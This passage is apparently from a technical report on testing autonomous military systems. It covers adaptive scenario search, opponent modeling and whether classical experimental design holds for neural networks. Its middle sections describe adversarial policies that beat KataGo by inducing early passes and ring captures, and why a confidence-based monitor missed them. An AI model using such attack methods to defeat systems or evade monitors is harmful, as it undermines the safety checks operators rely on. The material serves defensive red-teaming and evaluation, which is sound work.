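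The search was most useful for rare outcomes. The share of boundary samples on the most common boundary fell by 20%, and the share on each of the others rose by at least 50%. The search was less successful at getting samples close to the boundaries, reducing the average distance by only about 10%.

That distance matters because the two runs in a pair should differ very little. According to Mullins, a distance of 0.01 on the program's standardized scale could correspond to a 27-minute change in the start time or a 457-meter change in the position of a small obstacle. More runs would help only slowly, because halving each of the 18 ranges creates 2¹⁸, or 262,144, regions. Even 883,000 runs average only 3.4 per region.

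Some pairs were still informative. In one pair, the vehicle failed to find a way around two long barriers in both scenarios, but the scenarios differed in the period allowed for transmitting data. With the shorter period, the vehicle gave up on the barriers earlier to transmit in time, which saved energy, and it completed the mission. It then became trapped between the barriers and a forbidden area, and went home through the forbidden area as its battery ran low. With the longer period, it stayed out of the forbidden area but failed the mission.

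An engineer would hardly expect a tighter deadline to turn a failed mission into a completed but unsafe one. The two scenarios also differed in the positions of several obstacles, so Mullins had to study the vehicle's path and the estimated importance of each factor to identify the transmission period as the likely cause. Rerunning the first scenario with only that period changed would be a more direct check.

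### When the same scenario gives different results

The searches work best if a scenario always gives the same result. In their 2019 article, Mullins and colleagues study what happens with random variation. They blur the boundaries of an artificial function so that the probability of getting the wrong mode at distance d from a boundary is:

P = ½ e^(−d²/2c²)

The width of the blur is set by c. If c is 0.1 and each factor runs from 0 to 1, the probability is 50% at the boundary, 30% at a distance of 0.1 and 7% at 0.2. The search still found the right regions when the blur was narrow. By c = 0.35, the search was spreading its runs much as a Sobol design does, because outcomes were uncertain almost everywhere.

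Random failures that can happen anywhere are a bigger problem. A single chance failure among successes makes neighboring results differ, so the program adds runs where there is no boundary. In Mullins's tests, the search's performance dropped steeply as the rate of these failures rose from zero to 10%, although it remained better than a Sobol design.

The choice of score also affects which scenarios a search favors. Mullins simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random currents and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position. In many scenarios, the vehicle followed nearly the same path each time but sometimes just missed its survey area, so its pass/fail score varied a great deal although its decisions did not. In another scenario, with a strong tide, it sometimes continued and sometimes turned back to save energy. The pass/fail score varied less there, but the vehicle's closest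 distance to the survey area varied much more. A search based on pass/fail scores would therefore have favored the scenarios with navigation errors over the one in which the vehicle's decision changed.

Searching with every available measurement divides the runs among too many boundaries. RAPT arranges the scores in a tree, with overall mission and safety success at the top and measurements such as distances at the bottom. It searches with the top scores first and then sorts the same runs by the lower ones. If this reveals an interesting change, the team can search again using only the relevant measurement.

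### Searches with other aims

Some programs search for failures rather than boundaries. S-TaLiRo, one of the tools Mullins reviews, lets engineers write a requirement in a formal language that can describe timing. It calculates how close each run came to breaking the requirement and moves toward scenarios with a smaller margin. Engineers have used it on simulated cars, measuring collision speed to look for crashes that the car only just failed to avoid.

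Mullins objects that such searches need a well-designed measure and that, after finding one failure, they spend their remaining runs refining that failure. The second objection matters more when the team has to tell a commander where the vehicle is reliable than when it only needs to show that the vehicle breaks a safety rule, since one failure is enough to show that.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system could fail. An early use was on ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions. The search program chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors or another aircraft's turns, at each step of a simulation. It scores a sequence of disturbances higher if it ends in a failure and if the disturbances are more probable. Suppose one collision needs a gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs two independent sensor errors with a probability of 1 in 20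 each. The second has a probability of 1 in 400, so the search would rank it higher. The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities engineers supply, which are hard to estimate for an enemy's actions.

LANTERN searches military simulations for rare and extreme results. In a demonstration, it found one type of rare extreme with about 3% of the computation needed by Monte Carlo simulation, which chooses scenarios at random. Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare results, so this figure doesn't show how LANTERN would compare with another adaptive method. LANTERN's aim also differs from RAPT's, because results can change gradually up to an extreme without crossing a boundary.

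Testers can also search for changes in performance between software versions. Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, used adaptive scenarios and clustering to test software that steers a surface vessel around other ships, and found several types of unexpected failure. To compare two versions, he fitted a surrogate model to the results of each. An engineer can then estimate how one version would have performed in scenarios run only on the other, and group the cases where the newer version does worse.

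### Why searched runs give the wrong average

Adaptive search concentrates runs near the performance boundary, so the failure rate across those runs is a biased estimate of the rate across the whole factor space. Suppose a vehicle fails in 5% of all conditions. A team makes 10,000 runs, half spread evenly across the factor space and half close to the boundary, where the vehicle fails half the time. The first group contains 250 failures and the second contains 2,500, so the overall failure rate is 27.5%. Adding runs in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias. If the vehicle failed in most conditions, the same search would underestimate its failure rate.

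Statisticians can sometimes correct a biased sample by giving less weight to the kinds of run it contains too often, but they need to know how likely each scenario was to enter the sample. RAPT makes this hard to work out because it simulates only the candidates with the highest grades, and the grades depend on all the earlier results.

It is simpler to keep a separate group of evenly spread runs and calculate averages only from those. While preparing for a Navy sea trial, Mullins allocated 30,000 simulated scenarios to a search of the whole factor space and 120,000 to the adaptive search. He reports that 93% of the completed scenarios achieved the mission's objectives and 57% broke a safety rule. Because these percentages combine both groups, they depend partly on which scenarios the adaptive search selected. The first group alone would have given a better estimate of how often the simulated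 vehicle failed across the factor space.

### Boundaries the search never finds

A search can refine a boundary only after some run has landed on the far side of it, or close enough to change the fitted model. Suppose the vehicle fails in one connected region that fills 1/10,000 of the factor space. A first batch of 10,000 random runs has a 37% chance of missing that region, and a batch of 30,000 has a 5% chance.

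The grading formula can then keep the search away. It multiplies variation by distance, so a candidate whose neighbors all succeeded has zero variation and gets a grade of zero, however far away those neighbors are. On the artificial functions with two inputs, the search explored the rest of the space after covering the known boundaries. With 18 factors, it may use up its runs long before that. Reserving a fixed share of every batch for evenly spread runs would prevent the search from abandoning regions where every run so far has succeeded, but would leave fewer runs for refining known boundaries.

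Before the sea trial, Mullins chose five boundary pairs from about 123,000 completed simulations and ran 2,000 random variations around each of the ten scenarios. The new runs revealed boundaries that his main search had missed near three of the five pairs. In one case, a slight change in the data transmission period determined whether the vehicle surveyed one, two or three areas. The check worked because he already knew which regions to sample. A similar check across the whole factor space would need far more runs than the search itself.

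## Testing against an opponent that adapts

A navy testing an undersea vehicle can weight its results by how common each kind of weather is, because the weather does not depend on how well the vehicle performs. The same weighting can fail for enemy tactics, because an enemy will use a tactic more often if it works. For example, an enemy who finds out that the vehicle handles jamming badly will jam it more often. Adaptive search does not remove this difficulty, since a tool such as RAPT can search scenarios without modeling an opponent that learns.

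### Two measures of performance

Suppose an enemy can interfere with the vehicle's mine search in three ways:

| Enemy tactic | Vehicle's success rate |
|---|---|
| Decoys on the seabed | 0.95 |
| Continuous jamming | 0.90 |
| Intermittent jamming | 0.30 |

*Average performance* assumes a fixed mix of threats. If tactic i makes up a share wᵢ of missions and the vehicle succeeds against it at a rate pᵢ, then:

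average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

With equal shares, the average is 0.72. If planners expect intermittent jamming in only 10% of missions and split the rest evenly, the average rises to 0.86.

*Performance against the best response* is the success rate when the enemy always uses the tactic that works best against this vehicle:

best response = min(p₁, p₂, p₃) = 0.30

The planners' forecast does not appear in this formula, so a more optimistic forecast cannot improve the result.

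The enemy can quickly learn which tactic works best. If it tries each one five times and keeps the one that stopped the vehicle most often, it settles on intermittent jamming about 97% of the time. The vehicle would then complete only about 36 of its first 100 missions. This assumes that the enemy can see whether a mission succeeded. An enemy that never learns which mines the vehicle found, or that has only one kind of jammer, may stay close to a fixed mix of tactics, and the average is then the better forecast.

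A vehicle can also make its behavior harder to learn by choosing between search plans at random. Suppose a second plan succeeds at rates of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 against the same three tactics. If the vehicle always uses this plan, the enemy can hold its success rate to 0.40. If it instead picks the first plan at random in 38% of missions and the second in the rest, it succeeds at a rate of 0.61 against decoys or intermittent jamming and 0.71 against continuous jamming, so the enemy can't hold it below 0.61. Testers who fix the random seed to make missions repeatable would remove this protection from the test.

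In game theory, a strategy's *exploitability* is how much better an opponent can do against it than against perfect play. If these two plans are the only ones available, perfect play limits the enemy to a success rate of 0.39. The enemy's best response to a vehicle that always uses the first plan has a success rate of 0.70, so the exploitability is 0.31.

### Putting an opponent into a test

A *red force* or *red team* plays the enemy in a military test. Testers can control its behavior to very different degrees:

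| Opponent | What the test measures | Can the team repeat it? | Are the runs independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat type as a factor with fixed levels | Success against each listed tactic | Yes | Yes, if the team assigns tactics at random |
| Scripted red force | Success against one plan and its planned reactions | Mostly | Yes, while the script and the software stay the same |
| Free play by a human red team | Success against these people, with what they know so far | No | No, because the red team learns from each run |
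| Opponent trained by reinforcement learning | Success against the best strategy that training found | Yes, once training stops | Yes after training, but not during it |

With fixed levels, analysts can treat the tactic as a factor like sea state or seabed type and estimate its interactions with both. The lowest success rate among the listed tactics is an upper limit on the success rate against the enemy's best response, which may be a tactic nobody listed. But the lowest of several measured rates tends to understate the vehicle's true success rate against that tactic. If the vehicle's true success rate is 90% against all three tactics and the team runs 30 missions against each, the lowest of the three results will average about 85%. The team should therefore run new missions against the apparently worst tactic before reporting a figure for it.

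A scripted red force can react during a mission, for example by sending a patrol boat if the vehicle surfaces, but it begins the next mission with the same plan. This makes it easy to compare two software versions. However, the developers may learn the script and adjust the software to beat it, and a good score is then little evidence of how the software would perform against any other enemy.

In free play, the red team tries to win however it can. Suppose it spreads the three tactics evenly over ten missions, notices what works, and uses intermittent jamming for the next twenty. The expected success rate over all thirty missions is 44%. If the red team took 25 missions to notice, the expected rate for the same vehicle would be 65%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for the first result, but it assumes the same chance of success in every mission and doesn't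 account for how quickly the red team learned. The red team may also jam only in rough water, where jamming works best, and analysts then cannot separate the effect of jamming from the effect of rough water.

One remedy is to treat each red team as a whole plot in a split-plot design. Six red teams that play ten missions each provide six independent observations, not sixty, of how fast people learn to beat the vehicle. The teams must start without any contact with one another. Using several red teams is expensive, and a program that can afford only one should report the results mission by mission, in order, instead of averaging them.

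A reinforcement-learning opponent plays against a copy of the system in a simulator, often for very many games, and gradually adopts the tactics that win. Testers can then stop its training and repeat the same contest as often as they like. But training involves chance, so a second training run may find a different weakness in the system. Testers who run ten thousand games against one trained opponent can measure its win rate precisely, but they won't learn whether another opponent would do better.

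*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for situations in which game-playing software makes mistakes, without training an opponent. This search is faster than learning a best response, but a mistake matters less if no enemy could create the situation that causes it.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

The most detailed public experiments with trained opponents concern Go, a board game in which two players place stones to control territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and raising the number of search steps, called *visits*, can make it stronger. The paper estimates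 that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

The researchers trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, progressing from early versions to stronger ones. The attackers could query KataGo's neural network for its move in any position, but could not see the network's internal values. The first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favored the attacker. They then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

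A second attacker, trained against the protected version, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the protected program at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo only partly. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the unprotected version (95% interval roughly 58% to 84%).

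Both attackers lose to human amateurs. A test that ranked opponents by general skill and used only the strongest would have missed the weakness. A monitor that relied on KataGo's own confidence would also have missed it for most of the game, because KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring.

### Attempts to defend the programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the ring. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even though that version used only 32 visits. An acceptance test against that attacker would have shown the problem as fixed. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended versions, and it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

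Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was the cause. They then trained new attackers against each program:

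| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

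The rows involve six attackers. The one that won 91% used a new trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeated positions then stopped it from recapturing them. The others used variations of the ring. Humans find these about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training against one variation did not reliably carry over to the next.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenses. However, the attacker that won 81% used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat.

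If training keeps returning to the ring, a long series of attacks may explore only one weakness thoroughly. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in attackers trained against language models. A team that wants to claim it has tested for more than one weakness should start its training runs from different points, as Tseng and colleagues did when they found the trick with the two stones.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to vehicles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be easier to defend than most settings, because it has exact rules and few legal moves, and a program trained against itself has always faced an opponent trying to beat it. An enemy has many more ways to interfere with a vehicle at sea than with a Go program.

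Human opponents adapt with far fewer games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one after studying it for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, and lost the first game. In the second he changed his reply to the same opening move, and a long standard sequence then settled about a quarter of the board. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that this left KataGo fewer variations later, and that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice.

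The match has the usual defects of free play as a test of KataGo. Two wins in three games give a 95% interval of about 9% to 99% for Shin's true success rate, and even that treats the second game as a repeat of the first. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same head start.

### Air-combat trials

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held a similar contest, with simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. The winning program, which Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which a real sensor could not provide.

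Five wins out of five are consistent with a true win rate as low as 48%, again treating the fights as independent. The contest also measured performance only against a skilled pilot who was new to this opponent and had very little time to look for a counter-tactic. A pilot with a hundred practice fights might have found a weakness.

Live trials followed on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots aboard. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 in California. DARPA announced the trials in April 2024 without saying which side had won. It reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so analysts could not treat the flights as repeated runs of one system. The trials are better evidence that software can fly safely close to a maneuvering aircraft than that it can beat an enemy who has studied the software.

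The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using the X-62A late in testing, after simulation and small drones and before the operational aircraft. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), an Air Force handbook, suggests adapting the methods used to train and evaluate pilots. For air combat, this could mean a series of fights against instructors who have seen how the software flew last time.

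### Are the weaknesses realistic?

A program manager may object that a trained opponent finds weaknesses no real enemy would use. The opponent can practice against the system far more times than any enemy could fight it, and it may rely on access to the system's software. It may also win by exploiting a mistake in the simulated physics, and engineers could then spend months fixing a problem that does not exist at sea.

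The first attack on KataGo supports this objection. It relied on a computer scoring rule that counts lost stones, which human players would normally agree to remove, and it worked only when KataGo used little or no search.

The ring attack supports the opposite view, that people judge plausibility by the opponents they have already faced. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Most experts would probably have dismissed a strategy that loses to amateurs. Yet a Go expert on the research team learned this one from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players later used the same kind of attack on several other programs.

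An enemy may not need direct access to the software either. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but human players who understood the attack could adapt it to beat both programs.

Which argument is better therefore depends on the weakness, and testers can check it without polling experts. They can repeat the winning tactic in a second simulator to see whether it depends on an error in the first. Then they can explain the tactic to a human red team and ask them to carry it out in live trials with equipment an enemy could own. If the red team succeeds, the tactic is plausible enough that the weakness needs fixing. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better-equipped enemy might still succeed.

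A test can confirm a weakness, but it cannot show how likely an enemy is to discover it. If a trained opponent wins 90% of the time with a tactic, that rate applies only once the enemy uses the same tactic.

### Measuring how fast each side adapts

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes that testers record the encounters, days or resources a red team needs to work out the system's behavior and develop a reliable counter. The testers would then compare this with the time the developers need to respond.

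The report's example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. In 2018 professional players found a counter-strategy within a single game. A retrained version beat the world champions 2–0 the next year. But when OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days, some players learned to beat it consistently, revealing a weakness that the championship match alone would not have shown.

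The toy case shows why both speeds matter. Suppose the enemy meets the undersea vehicle once a day, spreads its tactics evenly for 20 days and then uses only intermittent jamming. Each fix restores the vehicle's original success rates until the enemy finds an equally serious weakness. Over the whole cycle, the vehicle succeeds in 42% of missions if the navy fields a fix 50 days after the enemy switches to jamming, and in 58% if it does so after 10 days.

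Porter and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage because the navy has to retest the vehicle's decision-making software after any change, since the change may break something that used to work. In the Go results, training a defense took far fewer resources than finding the attack, but the defense protected mainly against that one attack. Testers should therefore check whether old attacks still work on each new version and also let a red team or training program look for new ones.

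The September 2025 guidebook recommends a similar cycle, in which testers routinely probe the system with varied attacks and change those attacks as they learn about the system. It also recommends using realistic adversary AI in simulated scenarios, checking each layer of the system's defenses, and documenting how it responds. The guidebook warns that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats, and that repeated adversarial trials cost money and wear out equipment.

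Its advice on adversarial testing is broad. It gives no method for deciding how many attacks are enough or for analyzing runs against an opponent that learns. A program could follow all of the advice and still report only an average success rate over the attacks it tried. The test plan could prevent this by requiring the program to report the system's lowest confirmed success rate, the tactic that caused it, and the effort the red team spent finding that tactic.

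The guidebook also calls for red teams to keep attacking a system after it enters service. Such tests could show how long each fix lasts, provided the red team gets every new software release and the records of earlier attacks.

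## Do the assumptions of classical test design hold for neural networks?

Statisticians developed the standard test designs for crops, chemical plants and weapons, where most conditions have fairly gradual effects. Neural networks may behave differently. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argued that the possible states of an autonomous system are too complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. It made an exception for systems with few inputs, such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold.

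A designed experiment can be useful without guaranteeing coverage, because its main purpose is to estimate effects. The estimates depend on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What it allows testers to do |
|---|---|
| Only a few factors matter | Screen a long list of factors in a small number of runs |
| High-order interactions are small | Run a fraction of the combinations |
| Performance between tested points resembles performance at them | Predict results in untested conditions |
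| Errors are independent and their variance is stable | Calculate margins of error and power from the number of runs |
| The system stays the same during the test | Analyze all the runs together |
| The system responds to the recorded factors | Tell operators which conditions help or harm performance |

### Few factors matter

The undersea team could screen ten factors in 32 missions and then focus on the few that had much effect. Engineers testing a hull or an engine know from physics that they can ignore many conditions. A network that processes sonar images takes in thousands of pixel values, and training may make it sensitive to any of them.

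In 2024 the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities that does research for the Defense Department, reported an experiment on which conditions affect an image detector. The researchers used RarePlanes, an open collection of satellite images of aircraft. The five factors were image resolution, type of landscape, hour of day, season and the camera's angle from the vertical. The researchers trained 31 detectors, leaving one level of one factor out of each detector's training images, and added a random label that should have had no effect. They had first developed the method on restricted radar images for Project Maven, a Pentagon image-recognition program.

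Resolution, landscape and hour of day had significant effects on all three measures of accuracy. Season had a significant effect only on recall, the share of aircraft the detector found. The random label had no significant effect, which suggests that the method does not label every factor significant. The researchers left out only one level at a time, so they could not tell whether omitting two together would reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

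*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) varied six factors in computer-generated scenes and measured how accurately a network outlined the objects. The analysis gave each factor an *F-statistic*, which compares the variation between the factor's levels with the variation within them and is close to 1 if the factor has no effect. Background complexity scored 89.8, light intensity 10.3, and occlusion (one object hiding another) and light direction just under 6. Camera angle and object material had no significant effect. Sarkar had deliberately held five of the factors constant in the training images, so the experiment shows that the analysis can find a planted weakness, but not how many factors matter to a typical network.

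Some factors mattered more than others in both experiments, so screening is still worthwhile. But four of the five factors in one experiment and four of the six in the other had some significant effect, so a plan that allows for only one or two important factors would be too small. Both experiments concern image recognition. Software that has learned to steer is harder to study this way because each action changes its next input, and two runs that start with the same settings can soon diverge.

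### High-order interactions are small

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a worked example in which a team studies the distance at which a driving system detects objects. Instead of 100 runs that change one factor at a time, the team uses 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of four factors, so it can also estimate interactions between them.

With more factors, the team has to leave out some combinations and assume they contain no surprises. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often that assumption fails for AI models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the text of each question in five ways, such as typing errors and odd capital letters. They applied each alteration at four strengths, which gave 20 versions of the image, 20 versions of the text and 400 combinations for each of 1,500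 questions.

Wan and Wang then selected the questions that a model answered correctly both in their original form and in all 40 versions with a single alteration. Two Qwen models answered 26–29% of these questions wrongly in at least one combination of alterations. In one case, slight blur and a few misread letters were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from black to brown. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, however, so an affected question failed in at most about nine of its 400 combinations on average.

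These failures barely change average accuracy, so they would have little effect on a regression model. The assumption is reasonable for estimating an average, but a team cannot use it to claim that no combination fails.

Covering arrays only partly solve the problem, because their guarantee depends on how the team defines the factors. If the image version and the text version are two factors with 20 levels each, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, 25 tests cover every pair, but a failure may occur only at a particular combination of all four settings. These smaller arrays found 53–57% of the affected Qwen questions. The same number of tests found 65–68% when Wan and Wang started with the strongest alterations, and about 80% when they based the order on other models' failures. For a military program, this suggests keeping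 detailed failure records from earlier detectors.

Researchers had already adapted covering arrays to machine learning. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) used them to choose which kinds of images a generator should produce when searching for a classifier's errors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) acknowledged that critics had challenged some applications of combinatorial coverage to deep learning.

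Sarkar's analysis examined one factor at a time, so it could not detect interactions. Sarkar also recommends an eight-run plan for five two-level factors and describes it as resolution IV, but eight runs can give only resolution III for that many factors, so an interaction could be mistaken for a main effect. The published results did not depend on that plan, because they came from balanced sets of 400 and 5,000 images.

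### Performance between tested points resembles performance at them

Testers often put their runs at the extremes and assume that milder conditions are no worse. Wan and Wang checked this by selecting the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of the strongest alterations. For the Qwen models, 11–14% of these questions failed in at least one other combination. Part of the reason may be that a strong text alteration could change different letters from a weak one, so it did not necessarily include the weak one's changes. The same can happen with natural conditions. Dense fog, for example, may hide the glare that confuses a camera in light fog.

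Networks can also react to changes too small for a person to notice. Suppose a network's score for "mine" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the direction is random for each pixel, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

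Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes they often behave roughly like such a sum. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML* (2023), which reviewed earlier research, described several techniques for finding small changes that make a network misclassify its input. Ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to produce such a change, so a designed test will probably miss the weakness, but an enemy who can put patterns on an object has a reason to look for it.

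Testers of a whole vehicle have a good reply to these results, because a mission response can change gradually even when the network's output jumps. Suppose the truck's obstacle detector always works when visibility is above 50 meters and never works below that. Fog drifts, so visibility along the route varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 meters. If it follows a normal distribution, the detector works in these shares of the images:

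| Average visibility on the route | Share of images in which the detector works |
|---|---|
| 70 m | 98% |
| 60 m | 84% |
| 50 m | 50% |
| 40 m | 16% |
| 30 m | 2% |

A regression model can fit this curve from a few levels of visibility, although the detector itself has no gradual change at all.

Averaging does not help when one decision determines the rest of the mission. If a vehicle switches to a more powerful thruster setting when the current reaches a certain strength, its remaining charge will drop sharply at that strength, however long the mission lasts. Sparrow and colleagues also argue that mission results alone cannot show that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers need records of what the system perceived and how it chose its action, because a mission may succeed despite a bad decision.

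A team can check the assumption by placing a few runs between the main test points and comparing the results with the model's predictions. It can also choose levels according to how the network behaves, which is safer than dividing a range into equal parts. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) treats two conditions as similar if a detector responds to them similarly. By this measure, visibilities of 100 and 200 meters would be close together for the truck, while 45 and 55 meters would be far apart. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that covering arrays for machine learning also require some division of this kind, for example of a drone's speed.

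Sequential designs relax the assumption further because the team does not have to decide in advance where the response will curve. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommended them in 2024 for electronic warfare systems that use machine learning. Test facilities can typically complete only a couple of thousand runs over a few weeks, so it suggested starting with a sparse plan and adding runs where the system's response varies most or the predictions are worst.

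Testers should not make this assumption about a network's output without evidence. It is a reasonable starting point for mission results if the team checks it with intermediate runs and looks separately for points where the software changes mode.

### Errors are independent and their variance is stable

The usual formulas for power and margin of error treat each result as independent. A sonar can record 100 images in one pass over a mine, but those images share the same water, seabed and route, so a detector that misses the mine in one image will probably miss it in the next. A team that counts them as 100 independent results will therefore overestimate how much evidence it has.

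Survey statisticians correct for such groups with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images in each pass. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation due to differences between passes. It is 0 if images from the same pass are no more alike than images from different passes, and 1 if every image in a pass gives the same result. The *effective sample size* is the total number of images divided by the design effect, and it is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average.

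Suppose a team records 1,000 images in ten passes and the detector finds the mine in 80% of them. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, and the 1,000 images are worth only about 20 independent ones. Other values of ρ give these results:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 503 | ±3.5 points |
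| 0.1 | 10.9 | 92 | ±8 points |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 20 | ±18 points |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 11 | ±24 points |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | ±25 points |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, the images are much closer to ten independent observations than to 1,000. The true margins are somewhat wider than the table shows, because the team has only ten passes for estimating how much passes differ.

Recording more images in the same passes hardly helps. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 images from ten passes are equivalent to only about 20 independent images. Spreading the original 1,000 images over 100 passes, with ten in each, would make them equivalent to about 182. The team should therefore spend its money on more passes.

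The formula assumes that any two images from a pass are equally alike, although neighboring images are usually more alike than images from opposite ends of the pass. Analysts can avoid this assumption by giving each pass a single score, such as the share of images in which the detector found the mine. The Test Science Research Document Library also lists a 2024 introduction to functional data analysis, a family of methods that can treat a whole radar track as one observation. Both approaches keep the detail within a pass without treating it as data from separate trials.

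Grouping causes less trouble when a team compares two detectors on the same images. Because the water and seabed are the same for both detectors, much of the difference between passes cancels out. The team still needs several passes to know whether the detector that did better would also do better elsewhere.

Failures can also be dependent across vehicles. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes and may fail at the same time. If each of ten vehicles has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if one shared weakness causes every failure. A team that tests all ten in the same bay therefore learns little more about that weakness than it would from testing one.

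The variance of a network's results can also change with the conditions. The center's 2024 report found that models' performance varied more on test images with combinations of features that were missing from their training data. If analysts estimate one variance for the whole test, their margins of error will be too narrow for unfamiliar conditions and too wide for familiar ones.

Richer models can deal with much of this. Logistic regression accounts for pass/fail results varying most when the success rate is near 50%. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) recommends Poisson regression, in which the variance rises with the average, for counts such as the number of failures during a long test. A different analysis doesn't always require a different design. Addison Adams found in a 2023 study that ordinary D-optimal designs generally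 had more power than designs tailored to pass/fail results, even when analysts used logistic regression.

Single images are usually not independent, but a team can largely restore independence by counting each pass, rather than each image, as one observation and varying the conditions between passes. The team should not assume that the variance is constant, but it can often model how the variance changes if it has enough data from unfamiliar conditions.

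### The system stays the same during the test

The undersea team's 128 missions take 64 days. If the developers update the software every week, the team will test nine or ten versions, with about 14 missions on each. That is far too few to estimate all 56 coefficients for any one version.

The team could treat each version as a block, which allows for one version being better than another overall. But this assumes that current, clutter and the other factors have the same effect in every version, and retraining a network can change those effects. After finding that background complexity affected the errors more than any other factor, Sarkar retrained the network with extra scenes and a penalty for responding to the background. The F-statistics changed like this:

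| Factor | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |

The new version was more accurate overall, and scored 0.998 out of 1 for matching the true outlines, up from 0.948. An F-statistic is a ratio, so camera angle may account for a large share of a very small remaining error. Still, a team that had dropped camera angle from its plan after testing the first version would have missed the change.

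A vehicle can also change without retraining. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's 2024 report, engineers often compress or convert a network to fit the computer it will run on, which can introduce defects that slow it down or make it use more resources. In the report's simulations, damaged pixels and a lens that let through less light also changed the detector's performance. A camera that gets dirtier over a month of trials could have the same effect.

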